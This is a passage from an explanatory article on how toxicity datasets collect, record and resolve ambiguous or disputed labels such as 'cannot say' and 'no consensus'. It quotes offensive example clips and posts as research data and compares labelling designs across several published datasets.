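# Ambiguous and "no consensus" labels in toxicity datasets: collecting, measuring and training on unclear items

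## What "cannot say" and "no consensus" mean

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates whether text or speech is abusive. Publishers and social platforms use classifiers to moderate comments, and researchers use them to check what language models write. Developers train a classifier on examples that people, called raters, have labelled toxic or not toxic, then test it on other labelled examples. Each text or audio clip that raters label is an item. Raters agree at once on many items, but datasets also need a way to record items without a settled label. Two such labels, "no consensus" and "cannot say", are easy to confuse. "No consensus" means that the raters split, while "cannot say" means they agreed that nobody could tell from the material in front of them.

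Datasets define toxicity differently. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, introduced Civil Comments, a set of 1.8 million comments from online forums. A comment is labelled toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that would make someone want to leave the conversation, and 8% of the comments have that label. In MuTox, a set of short speech clips in 30 languages, toxic language is language that people typically consider offensive, threatening or harmful, and the guidelines list profanity as one form. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, relabelled the English and Spanish test clips of MuTox. They marked a Spanish speaker's remark that the human race is "a shitty race" as toxic because of its profanity. That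 remark probably wouldn't make anyone want to leave a conversation, so it may not be toxic under the Civil Comments definition.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers return a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. Whoever runs the classifier picks a threshold, and the program flags every item at or above it. Human labels are often converted the same way. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Civil Comments, stored each comment's toxicity as a number from 0 to 1, and its public competition counted 0.5 or more as toxic. Perspective API, the scorer that Borkan and colleagues tested, became the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service.

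Comparing a classifier's flags with the true labels gives four outcomes. Take 1,000 comments, of which 80 are toxic (the Civil Comments proportion), and an invented classifier:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic (80) | 60 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| Non-toxic (920) | 46 false positives | 874 true negatives |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-toxic comments that the classifier flags, here 46 of 920, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, 60 of 106, or 57%. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, 60 of 80, or 75%. Although the FPR is only 5%, 43% of the flags are wrong, because non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by more than eleven to one. Recall can be far lower in practice. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Instagram's classifier flagged only 27%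 of the comments that a majority of participants rated toxic.

These figures all change with the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic item scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, so a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. If two toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.4 and two non-toxic ones score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, and the AUC is 0.75.

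All of these measures need a true label for each item they count. Borkan and colleagues assume a test set with reliable labels, but say this is a significant assumption that does not hold in all uses.

### Two clips without a settled label

Three raters per language answered "yes", "no" or "cannot say" for each relabelled MuTox clip, then discussed the clips they disputed. Of the 1,954 clips, 40 ended with the label "cannot say" and 8 with "no consensus".

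In one English clip a speaker says, "We are gonna have a talk, you and me. You fuckers". This could be a joke among friends or a threat to strangers. The raters could not tell which, and the final label is "cannot say". Bell and colleagues define that label to mean that the raters agree the clip does not contain enough information to decide.

In a Spanish clip a speaker says, in translation, "if I defeat him and kill him, then you will be our servants". The raters could not agree on any label, even "cannot say", so the clip is "no consensus". Bell and colleagues cite it as an example of how hard it can be to tell real toxicity from quotation or reading aloud. The line closely follows Goliath's challenge to the Israelites in the First Book of Samuel, and several raters noticed that many of the clips came from Bible passages or sermons. Another Spanish clip contains the demand to "hand over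 those wicked people from Gibea, so that we can kill them", and its final label is "toxic" even though the raters knew it was a Bible passage.

"No consensus" records that raters still disagreed after discussion, but not why. They may be sure of opposite answers, or one may be sure while the other two think nobody can know. The number of "no consensus" labels also depends on whether raters discuss their votes. When the raters first voted separately, they were unanimous on only 66% of clips, so labeling every split vote "no consensus" at that stage would have produced hundreds of these labels instead of eight.

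"Cannot say" is more informative, but it depends on what the raters knew. The clips last 2 to 8 seconds and often break off mid-sentence, which Bell and colleagues think probably inflated the number of "cannot say" answers. The instructions also discouraged raters from guessing a speaker's identity, so clips with a reclaimed slur typically ended up as "cannot say", even though someone who knew the speaker might have had no doubt.

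### Five ways for an item to be unclear

Dataset builders have traditionally assumed that each item has one correct label and that disagreement is noise that a vote should remove. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) traces the decline of this assumption through the research literature. Chew, Eckman and colleagues argue in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) that treating all disagreement as noise obscures the difference between ambiguous items, divergent interpretations and simple mistakes. For toxicity, we can usefully separate five situations.

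A single rater may be unsure about a comment. Civil Comments lets raters choose "Hard to Say" alongside "Very Toxic", "Toxic" and "Not Toxic", and that answer is one rater's vote rather than a finding about the comment. Raters can also be unsure when they have no such option. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on toxicity labelling, notes that the same rater may answer differently when shown a borderline comment again. It attributes this partly to rating scales that have no way to mark a comment as slightly toxic.

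Raters may instead agree that they cannot tell, as with the "You fuckers" clip. *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tweet that reads, in full, "Wtaf, a farce in three parts:". Without the rest of the thread, raters have little to judge. Zhang and colleagues distinguish disagreement that shrinks as raters get more context, expertise or time from disagreement that stays the same however much they get. Disagreement caused by missing context is the first kind.

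The remaining disagreement is between raters who are each confident. "2nd wave about to be a bitch", another tweet from Sandri and colleagues, is offensive to people who hear the swear word as an insult and harmless to people for whom it has lost its force. More facts about the tweet will not make them agree. There is evidence that such splits are real in HateXplain, a dataset in which raters label posts as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlight the words that justify their choice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared the highlights on posts that split raters between hateful and offensive. For 73.1% of the pairs of raters who chose different labels, the overlap (shared words divided by all the words that either rater highlighted) was at least 0.3. The average overlap was 0.586, about the same as the 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label. So these raters mostly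 looked at the same words and drew different conclusions. This does not quite rule out carelessness, since two people skimming for slurs would also highlight the same slur, and Zhang and colleagues describe raters who work this way.

Raters who confidently disagree often still accept each other's readings as valid. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), raters reviewed their own disagreements about what 47 English Reddit comments implied. After they had corrected errors and set aside compatible answers, most of the remaining disagreements were of this kind, and raters rarely rejected a colleague's reading outright. The sample made this result more likely, because it contained only comments on which the raters already agreed about toxicity.

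Whether a comment is toxic can also depend on the policy, even when its meaning is clear. If a comment quotes a slur in order to condemn it, everyone may understand the writer's intent, but the label depends on whether the rules exempt quotation. Some systems put content like this in a separate class, "controversial". Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, measured how much guidelines affect agreement between raters. They randomly split 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Average agreement was 73.9% among raters who gave their personal feeling and 93.7% among those who applied detailed guidelines. The third group received only a short definition of hate speech, and its agreement was 72.5%, no better than for personal feeling. The one-sentence definition of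 toxicity that opens most dataset papers is therefore probably not detailed enough to serve as a policy.

An item can be unclear in more than one of these ways. The "You fuckers" clip lacks context, but it is also a policy case, because the MuTox guidelines count profanity as toxic. A rater who applied them literally could have answered "yes" whether or not the speaker was joking.

Finally, raters make mistakes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defines an annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as sloppiness, a misread instruction or a faulty interface. Estimates of how common errors are depend heavily on which posts are checked. A linguist working for Sandri and colleagues sorted 2,574 disputed tweets by cause and attributed only 12 to sloppy work, but those tweets came from a dataset with strict quality control. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales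 for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports many more problems in HateXplain. A classifier disagreed with the human label on 597 of 1,922 test posts, and two researchers who reviewed those 597 judged the human label problematic in 335. Some of the 335 were on the line between offensive and hateful, where confident disagreement is a likelier explanation than error. The researchers also reviewed only posts where the classifier and label differed, so the figure is not an estimate of the error rate for the whole dataset.

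A vote count does not tell these situations apart. Suppose that a form forces each of three raters to answer "toxic" or "not toxic". In this invented table the votes are identical from row to row:

| What lies behind the votes | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Majority label | What would settle the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater is unsure | Toxic | Toxic | Not toxic, on a coin toss | Toxic | Asking C again, or a finer scale |
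| Nobody can know | Toxic, a guess | Toxic, a guess | Not toxic, a guess | Toxic | The rest of the recording |
| Confident raters disagree | Toxic, sure | Toxic, sure | Not toxic, sure | Toxic | Possibly nothing |
| The policy is missing | Toxic, counts swearing | Toxic, counts swearing | Not toxic, ignores swearing | Toxic | A written rule on swearing |
| Raters made an error | Toxic, saw only a swear word | Toxic, saw only a swear word | Not toxic, read it all | Toxic | A second, careful look |

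A soft label, which keeps the share of votes for each answer instead of only the most common answer, does not distinguish the five rows either, because it is 0.67 toxic in all of them. Adding "cannot say" to the form would fix the second row, where all three raters would presumably choose it. But rater C in the first row might also choose it, and the answer would then have two different meanings.

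### Where a false positive can exist

If a classifier flags all five items, it has five true positives when scored against the majority label. But the flag in the error row is a false positive, because a careful reading shows that the item is harmless. In the policy row, the flag is correct under a rule against swearing and a false positive under a rule that permits it. Where nobody can know, there may well be a right answer, depending on whether the speaker was joking, but no one can determine it from the clip alone. Where confident raters disagree, there may be no fact to find beyond what each rater thinks.

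The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-toxic items that a classifier flags. Bell and colleagues report an FPR for the 48 clips labelled "cannot say" or "no consensus", and it is 0% for two of their four classifiers. But none of these clips is known to be non-toxic, so the figure is really the share of unclear clips that a classifier flags. A figure of 0% is a good result only if one has already decided that unclear clips should not be flagged.

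## Designing the answer options and the review of disputed items

The number of unclear items in a dataset depends partly on the items and partly on what its builders decide before labelling starts. They choose what to ask, whether raters may say they are unsure, how many raters see each item and what happens when they disagree. In four datasets that offer an unsure answer, its share ranges from 2% to 13%, and differences in design probably explain some of that range.

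### One policy or many opinions

Röttger and colleagues distinguish prescriptive guidelines, which set out one policy for every rater to apply regardless of their own opinion, from descriptive guidelines, which ask for each rater's own view. In the experiment comparing the two, the descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a link to the criteria. A platform that wants a model to apply its content rules needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how opinions differ needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues think either approach can be right, but that dataset builders who never choose one end up with labels that neither reflect one policy consistently nor record a clear range of opinion.

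The raters with detailed criteria agreed far more often than those going by personal feeling (93.7% against 73.9%), on 200 tweets that had all split the raters of an earlier dataset two to one. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was 0.78 with the criteria and 0.20 for personal feeling. Most of these disputed tweets could therefore be settled with a policy, which the earlier raters had lacked. However, the raters could answer only "hateful" or "not hateful", so some of the agreement may come from unsure raters falling back on the same default.

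An "unsure" answer means something different under each kind of guideline. Under prescriptive guidelines, which ask raters to apply a policy, it indicates a problem with the policy or the material. The rules may not cover the case, or they may depend on a fact the rater doesn't have, such as whether the speaker belongs to the group that a slur targets. Dataset builders can often fix this by amending the rules or supplying the fact. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement under prescriptive guidelines as a call to action, and the same reasoning applies to unsure answers.

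Under descriptive guidelines the rater is the authority on the question, so "unsure" is a valid result, like "don't know" in an opinion poll. A rater who has mixed feelings about a joke has not made a mistake, and a colleague cannot resolve those feelings for them.

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, introduced CREHate, a set of 1,580 posts that raters in Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore, the United States and South Africa labelled as hate or non-hate. The raters received a definition of hate speech, but the instructions also told them to label from their own cultural perspective and to consider how people of their nationality would see the post. A South African rater who answered "I don't know" might have been unsure what the post meant, or might have understood it but been unsure what other South Africans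 would think.

### Whether to offer an unsure answer

Without an unsure option, guesses look the same as judgements in the data. The usual objection is that raters will use the option to avoid thinking. Lee and colleagues evidently worried about this. They encouraged raters to choose hate or non-hate "as far as possible", and their opening page warned that they might reject the work of anyone who repeatedly answered "I don't know".

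Raters still chose "I don't know" for about 5% of labels, but much less often in the United States (2.7%) than in the other four countries (5.8% to 6.8%). Lee and colleagues recruited the American raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and accepted only its highly experienced "Masters". They suggest that these workers may have been reluctant to use the option. The American raters may also have found the posts easier to understand, since most came from sources with largely American users. This does not fully explain the gap, because Americans also rarely chose "I don't know" for posts from South African forums and news channels (3.4%, against 14.0% for Australians and 12.5% for Britons). I guess that the threat of rejection mattered more to people with a work record to protect, although Lee and colleagues did not test this.

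The other CREHate figures suggest that "I don't know" answers carry real information. Australians gave this answer for 4.8% of Australian posts, about a third of their rate for South African ones. It was also more common on posts that raters from the same country disagreed on. It was rarest on posts that everyone called hateful, followed by posts that everyone called non-hateful.

The option is worth having, and there are better ways to catch lazy raters than penalising its use. Lee and colleagues also placed four attention checks among the posts, two of which told the rater which answer to choose. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, checked the raters of a set of conversations between people and a chatbot, looking for those who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. They removed 19 of 123 raters from one part of the data for low-quality work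 of this kind. Such checks don't discourage honest raters from saying they are unsure, though they can wrongly flag someone who simply reads fast.

Offering an "I don't know" option also does not guarantee that the finished dataset will record annotators' doubt. Lee and colleagues collected five hate or non-hate answers per post from each country and took the majority. Because five is odd, every post got a definite label from every country, no matter how many people had answered "I don't know" during collection.

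### How to word it

In Civil Comments, Borkan and colleagues list "Hard to Say" between "Toxic" and "Not Toxic", where "slightly toxic" would go on a severity scale. A rater who is sure a comment is mildly rude might well pick "Hard to Say".

In *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) asked three raters for each of 44,671 social media posts whether the post could be considered offensive to anyone. The answers were "Yes, this could be offensive", "Maybe, I'm not sure", "No, this is harmless" and "I don't understand the post". The last option is useful because it separates raters who did not understand the post from those who understood it but cannot decide. "Maybe, I'm not sure" is less helpful. Since the question is whether a post could offend anyone, a rater who is quite certain that a few people would mind might naturally choose "maybe".

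DICES has a similar safeguard in a separate question. Before judging safety, raters said whether the conversation was in English, comprehensible and on a topic they knew. They then answered "No", "Yes" or "Unsure" to questions about harm, bias, misinformation, political content and policy violations.

The chip company NVIDIA let raters choose the label "Needs Caution" in Aegis, a dataset of exchanges between people and language models. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) added this category so that ambiguous requests would not have to count as unsafe, which would lead a system to block them. Developers can decide later whether to treat the category as safe or unsafe. However, the wording describes how a system should behave rather than what the rater knows, so someone who is sure that a question about medication doses is borderline and someone who has no idea what a request means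 could both reasonably choose it. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) kept the option in a later version of the dataset but reduced the human labels to a majority vote between safe and unsafe before training.

In *MuTox*, Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) offered "cannot say" as the unsure answer. They gave raters a detailed definition of toxicity that excluded remarks such as "I hate this movie!", but their published guidelines do not define "cannot say". When Bell and colleagues relabelled part of the data, they explained that it meant the audio was unclear, cut off or dependent on context. This is the best wording of the six because it directs raters to the evidence and leaves less room for using the answer to mean "mildly toxic".

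The share of unsure answers in each dataset, where the builders give one, is as follows:

| Dataset | Answer | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuTox, English | "Cannot say" | 2.7% | 547 of 20,000 clips |
| MuTox, Spanish | "Cannot say" | 2.0% | 391 of 20,000 clips |
| MuTox, relabelled by Bell and colleagues | "Cannot say" | 2.0% | 40 of 1,954 clips, after discussion |
| CREHate | "I don't know" | 2.7% to 6.8%, depending on country | Individual answers, averaged over posts |
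| DICES | "Unsure" | 6% | 36,400 overall ratings, one per rater and conversation |
| Aegis | "Needs Caution" | 13% | 3,461 of about 26,100 labels |

The rows in this table measure different things, so they do not rank the datasets by how ambiguous their material is. The MuTox rows count clips, and the CREHate row counts single answers. The DICES figure depends on how Aroyo and colleagues combined each rater's answers to 16 safety questions. One "Yes" made the overall rating unsafe, and the rating was "unsure" only if the rater answered "Unsure" at least once and never "Yes". The 6% therefore excludes a rater who answered "Unsure" about misinformation but "Yes" about bias.

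The material in these datasets is also atypical. Costa-jussà and colleagues used a text classifier to find clips that were likely to be toxic, and the people in the DICES conversations were trying to provoke the chatbot into unsafe replies, so the shares cannot be applied to everyday speech or comments.

### Whether to ask for a reason

Even a well-worded unsure answer covers several problems that need different remedies. Bell and colleagues gave raters an optional question about why they had made their decision, with boxes for "Unclear audio", "Clip too short" and "Other". The first two are faults in the recording. A better recording would not resolve doubts about whether a speaker is joking, quoting someone or using a reclaimed slur, but these all go under "Other". Separate boxes for "depends on who is speaking" and "the guidelines don't cover this" would have been more useful.

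In the original MuTox project, only raters who had called a clip toxic had to explain their choice. They identified the offending words or chose between a raised voice, an aggressive tone and a threat. The 938 clips labelled "cannot say" therefore have no explanation, although a reason would help most for those clips.

Asking for a reason need not take much time if only unsure raters have to give one. If 5% of answers are unsure and ticking a box takes 5 seconds, the question adds an average of a quarter of a second per answer, compared with the 30 to 45 seconds that Bell and colleagues' raters already spent on each clip.

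The choice of clip length in the MuTox projects shows why the reason for an unclear label matters. Costa-jussà and colleagues set limits of 2 and 8 seconds because raters had reported struggling to understand shorter clips, and longer ones might overload them. The upper limit made the task easier but removed sentences that would have shown whether a speaker was threatening someone or reading aloud. Bell and colleagues think longer clips would make it easier to separate those that are merely cut off from those that are ambiguous in themselves. Dataset builders who must keep clips short could let raters play the surrounding audio whenever they tick "Clip too short", and record how often the answer changes.

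The other decision was to discourage raters from inferring who was speaking, which is why a clip containing the words "He is your below average n\*\*\*a" ended as "cannot say". The rule is justified because raters would otherwise be guessing race from a voice. But Bell and colleagues acknowledge that it may skew the labels for certain dialects, such as African American English, where reclaimed words occur. A developer who then throws out the unclear clips removes some of the speech on which classifiers most need checking from the test set.

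Letting raters guess does not solve this. Sap and colleagues asked raters whether the author of an offensive post seemed to belong to the group it mentioned. Pairs of raters gave the same answer 94% of the time, largely because only about 5% of answers were "yes". Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.17. An unreliable guess about identity is hardly better than "cannot say", and it is harder to spot in the finished data. Where speakers have described themselves publicly, and it is ethical to use what they said, giving raters that information would be better than either.

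### How many raters

Most builders use three to five raters per item. Whether that is enough depends again on what the labels are for.

Suppose the labels should reflect public opinion, and 40% of the public would call a certain comment toxic. The majority label should then be "not toxic". With three randomly chosen raters, the chance of a toxic majority is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or 35%. With five raters it is still 32%, and with 101 it is about 2%. Adding a couple of raters therefore does little to prevent wrong labels on the items that divide people most. Röttger and colleagues say that a representative picture of opinion on each item needs dozens of raters, if not hundreds, and few datasets have nearly that many. DICES is an exception, with 104 raters for each of 350 conversations after some raters were removed.

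Having more raters per item also makes a dataset look more contentious, even if the items are identical. If 90% of people would call a clip harmless, three raters will be unanimous 73% of the time and ten raters only 35% of the time.

For labels that should follow a policy, extra votes mostly cancel out accidental errors, and who the raters are may matter more than how many there are. Aroyo and colleagues compared the majority vote of their large crowd with labels from in-house safety experts, where one expert rated each conversation and a pool of five verified the rating. The two differed on 34% of the 350 conversations. The experts' label was "unsafe" and the crowd's was "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse was true in 4%. Another hundred raters would hardly narrow this gap, because they would only make the estimate of the crowd's opinion more precise. These experts also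 define the guidelines for raters, so a company that wants its own policy applied should prefer their labels, though this doesn't mean the experts are right about safety.

### How Bell and colleagues reviewed disputed clips

After annotators vote, dataset builders can accept the majority label or review the disputed items. The relabelling of MuTox is a well-documented example of such a review.

Bell and colleagues used three raters for English and three for Spanish, all contributors to the paper. They chose speakers of different varieties, including British and American English and Cuban, European and Rioplatense Spanish, because a phrase can be harmless in one and rude in another. After a discarded trial run of 20 clips, each rater labelled roughly 950 clips alone. The raters also recorded which social groups a clip mentioned and corrected the automatic transcript, which stayed hidden until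 they had answered everything else. They met often while labelling to discuss problem cases and refine the guidelines, agreeing, for example, that describing violence, as a news report does, is not in itself violent language. This made their first votes less independent than strangers' votes would have been.

In the second stage, each rater worked alone, reviewing the majority labels and flagging any that seemed wrong. Clips on which all three raters had answered differently went forward without needing a flag. The remaining clips kept their majority labels.

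In the third stage, the three raters for each language met to discuss the flagged clips. Whoever had flagged a clip explained why, and the group tried to agree on a label, with "no consensus" as the last resort.

In the first round, raters agreed unanimously on 66% of clips, split two to one on 32% and gave three different answers on 2%. They therefore disagreed on about 660 of the 1,954 clips, but only about 137 (7% of the total) were flagged for discussion. On roughly four in five of the split clips, the outvoted rater saw the majority label and did not dispute it. Some of these raters had presumably made a mistake, while others may have disagreed but not strongly enough to argue. The published counts do not separate the two groups.

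Discussion usually produced a definite answer. Of the 137 clips discussed, at least 89 were labelled toxic or not toxic, since only 48 clips in total ended as "cannot say" or "no consensus". In one discussed clip, a speaker says, "Yeah, you just gotta stop being gay and God will be okay with you". The raters were unsure whether this was the speaker's own view or an impression of what other people say. They leaned towards toxic and chose that label, which does not record their doubt.

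The count of eight "no consensus" clips may include an error, which would matter because the number is so small. Bell and colleagues write that the raters reached no consensus on a Spanish clip about someone who "created this monster in the Middle East", because they could not tell what the monster was, but their table of examples lists the same clip as toxic.

### Discussion or more votes

Reviewing disputed items takes time that builders could use for more raters. At 30 to 45 seconds per clip, three first-round labels for each of the 1,954 clips took between 49 and 73 hours in total. Bell and colleagues do not say how long the later stages lasted. If each rater took 10 seconds to check a majority label and each group discussion took 5 minutes, the checking would add about 16 hours and the discussions about 34, counting all three people's time. Discussing all 660 or so split clips would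 have taken about 165 hours, so by this estimate the flagging stage saved more time than it took.

Those 50 hours would be enough for about two and a half more votes per clip at the first-round pace. Crowd workers would cost even less. Lee and colleagues offered £0.90 for 15 posts, or 6p a post, and at that rate two extra votes on every MuTox clip would cost about £235 before platform fees. Audio would probably cost more, because a clip takes longer to play than a short post takes to read.

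For labels that follow a policy, I think review is usually a better use of the budget than extra votes. When a clip is contentious because the rules don't cover it, five votes won't fill the gap, while a discussion can produce a new rule that also settles later clips. Bell and colleagues make a similar argument against crowd work, where people usually label in a single pass and a majority vote may discard a subtle reading as noise. Existing practice fits this too. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 datasets of hate speech and other abuse, and the three whose builders resolved disagreements through discussion or an expert were all on the prescriptive side.

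However, the evidence that discussion makes labels more accurate is weak. Bell and colleagues did not test whether a second group of three would reach the same labels. Their raters were colleagues who knew what the labels were for, and a confident person can talk two hesitant ones into an answer. Some of the benefit may have come from returning to the original audio, which made many ambiguous clips clearer during the group review. Asking raters to listen again on their own to the clips on which they were outvoted, before any meeting, would take less time and show how many disputes need discussion.

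Discussion is unsuitable for labels that record opinions, because it replaces the individual views the builder set out to collect. The money is better spent on more raters. A builder who isn't sure how the labels will be used can still hold discussions, as long as the dataset includes every rater's first answer, the reason for any "cannot say" and the final label as separate fields.

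## Finding out why an item is unclear

Dataset builders who keep every rater's answer know which items are disputed, but they rarely know why. An agreement figure for the whole dataset doesn't help much either. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), an early study of German posts about refugees, reported very low agreement. Vague rules, careless raters or honest differences of opinion could explain this, and each calls for a different remedy.

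Dataset builders can narrow down why an item is unclear by showing it again with its context, asking the same rater twice, comparing the words that raters highlight, comparing groups of raters, and rereading the policy.

### Where disagreement comes from

Zhang and colleagues sort the causes into four groups. Raters differ in background, beliefs and working habits. Comments may contain unfamiliar slang, disguised spellings or an insult buried in a long text. Instructions may leave out a type of case or the context that a rater needs. The fourth group is randomness, such as a misclick. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) gives ambiguous items, unsure raters and genuine disagreement as causes, and adds items for which several answers are correct.

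The families overlap, and they describe where a cause comes from more than how to detect it. It makes sense to check first for causes that more information would remove, because any remaining disagreement is then more likely to be genuine. Missing context and mistakes therefore come before differences between people. The policy comes last, because nobody can write a useful rule before knowing what the raters disagree about.

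How common each cause is depends on the material. For *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*, Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025) had master's students in data science relabel 1,983 Wikipedia comments from an earlier Jigsaw competition. Four or five students rated each of 1,561 of these comments. The researchers then read 60 comments that three raters had called toxic and two had not, and noted every possible cause of the split. In 46 of them the toxicity was open to interpretation, usually because people could reasonably differ on whether the comment was an insult. Eleven had a clear answer (seven toxic, four not) that two or three raters had missed. Only four lacked context.

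These proportions depend on what the researchers themselves considered debatable. The researchers also excluded comments with Jigsaw's more severe labels, so borderline cases are probably overrepresented. Missing context presumably explains a much larger share of the disputes in MuTox, where clips last at most 8 seconds.

Some of the sorting can happen while raters give their first answers. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had raters mark a range of acceptable toxicity ratings instead of a single point. The average width of the ranges measures ambiguity, meaning how unsure individual raters are, while less overlap between the ranges indicates more disagreement. Wide ranges often overlap by chance, so Chen and Zhang compared the actual overlap with what randomly placed ranges would produce.

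Suppose one rater accepts 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another accepts 0.7 to 0.9. The ambiguity is 0.2. The expected overlap is also 0.2 and the actual overlap is 0, so the disagreement score is 0.2. If both raters instead accept 0.1 to 0.9, the ambiguity is 0.8. Each range covers all of the other, so the disagreement score is 0.8 − 1, or −0.2. A forced choice between toxic and not toxic could produce one vote each way in both cases, even though the raters are confident and opposed in the first case and agree that they don't know in the second.

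### Show the item again with its context

*Context Sensitivity Estimation in Toxicity Detection* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and Androutsopoulos, 2021) gives the example of the reply "Keep the hell out". It looks hostile until one reads the post before it, "What was the title of that 'hell out' movie?"

To find out how often seeing the conversation changes a toxicity rating, Xenos and colleagues took 10,000 Civil Comments posts, each already labelled by ten raters who hadn't seen the conversation. Five new raters then labelled each post alongside its parent, the post it replied to. The share of raters who called the post toxic fell for 24.2% of posts, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for 66.1%. When the researchers converted these shares to toxic or non-toxic labels, 94.7% of posts kept the same label.

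The gap between falls and rises exaggerates the effect of context, because the two rounds had different numbers of raters. If every rater had a 5% chance of calling a certain post toxic, whether or not they saw the parent, ten raters would produce at least one toxic vote 40% of the time, and five raters only 23% of the time. By chance alone, the score would fall for 31% of such posts and rise for 21%. Context probably also has a real effect of uncertain size, since Xenos and colleagues had seen a change in the same direction in earlier work on a smaller dataset.

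Seeing the parent comment clearly changes how raters judge a few posts. In one reply, the writer accuses the other person of bigotry and asks, "Do all Chinese look alike to you?" Seven in ten raters who saw the reply alone called it toxic. None of the five who also saw the parent did, because the parent had blamed an unnamed "they" for ruining their own country's environment and then coming "here". For "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale", the toxicity score rose from 37% to 80% when raters saw the parent.

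Raters may not notice that context is missing. Zhang and colleagues point out that people who lack context infer it for themselves, and they may infer different things. A low number of "cannot say" answers is therefore weak evidence that raters had all the context they needed.

Madhyastha, Founta and Specia (2023), in *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, found that context made judgements harsher overall. They collected 1,500 Reddit comments that moderators had removed, each a direct reply to a submission with a title and an image. Some raters saw only the comment, while others also saw the title and image. The share of toxic judgements was 33.5% without context and 37.9% with it. Context also reduced agreement between raters. In the part of the study that compared men and women, Fleiss' kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.20.

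The wording of the task could explain the whole increase. Raters who saw the title and image judged the sample as a whole, so an offensive image could make a harmless comment count as toxic. In 15.7% of the toxic judgements, they marked only the context as toxic. Without those judgements the rate would be about 32%, slightly below the rate for comments shown alone.

The two studies also used different kinds of context. A parent post can show that someone provoked a sharp reply, whereas a title and image show what a comment is about and may reveal whom a vague remark insults. The Reddit moderators could see the whole page when they removed these comments, so the sample probably contains many whose offence is visible only in context. In contrast, most of the Civil Comments posts were harmless with or without the parent post.

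The effect of context also depends on the raters. In one batch of 500 Reddit comments, the majority of right-leaning raters called 10.2% toxic without context and 4.8% with it. For left-leaning and centrist raters, the share was around a quarter without context and higher with it. Dataset builders therefore can't assume that context makes comments look milder or harsher. They should also ask raters to judge the comment alone, even when the context is visible.

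A change in the average doesn't show whether raters became surer. Chen and Zhang tested this on 50 Wikipedia comments, with five raters per comment in each condition. For the five most ambiguous comments, showing new raters the parent comment reduced ambiguity by 25.7%. Extreme scores tend to fall on a second measurement anyway, but the same comments showed no significant drop when new raters received extra guidelines instead, so the context probably helped. Across all 50 comments, context raised disagreement by 3.5%, which was not significant by their standard. Understanding a comment better may lead raters to discover that they disagree about it.

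A stronger test would show the disputed items to the same raters again, giving context to only half of the raters. If both halves change their answers equally often, missing context was not the main problem. To save money, builders could start with the posts most likely to need context. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict from a post alone how much seeing the parent comment would lower its toxicity score, and it picked out the most affected posts with an AUC of 0.80.

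### Ask the same rater twice

The raters who see an item again without context also provide a measure of how well they agree with themselves. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, argue that researchers should report this self-agreement alongside agreement between raters. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) explains why the measure suits subjective questions. Two people can have different favourite ice cream flavours, but each should give the same answer when asked again.

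Suppose a rater is torn over a comment and calls it toxic 60% of the time. If they label it twice, the probability that their answers differ is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. For a confident rater who slips on 5% of answers, it is only 9.5%. If three torn raters each label the comment twice, there is an 86% chance that at least one of them changes their answer, compared with 26% for three confident raters. A single change is therefore only weak evidence that raters are unsure, while two or three are much stronger evidence.

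A few weeks seems a reasonable interval between the two readings, though this is only a guess. Raters who see the comment again after ten minutes may remember their first answer and repeat it. If a year passes, they may have changed their minds, which isn't a sign of carelessness and which Zhang and colleagues count as a separate cause of disagreement.

Asking a rater to label the same item twice also won't reveal consistent mistakes. A rater who calls everything with a swear word toxic, without reading the rest, will give the same wrong answer both times.

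### Compare the words that raters highlight

Asking raters to highlight the words behind their answer can expose some of these mistakes. If one person highlights an insult in the last line of a long post and another highlights only a mild remark at the top, the second person may not have read to the end. If both highlight the insult but choose different labels, they probably disagree about how serious it is.

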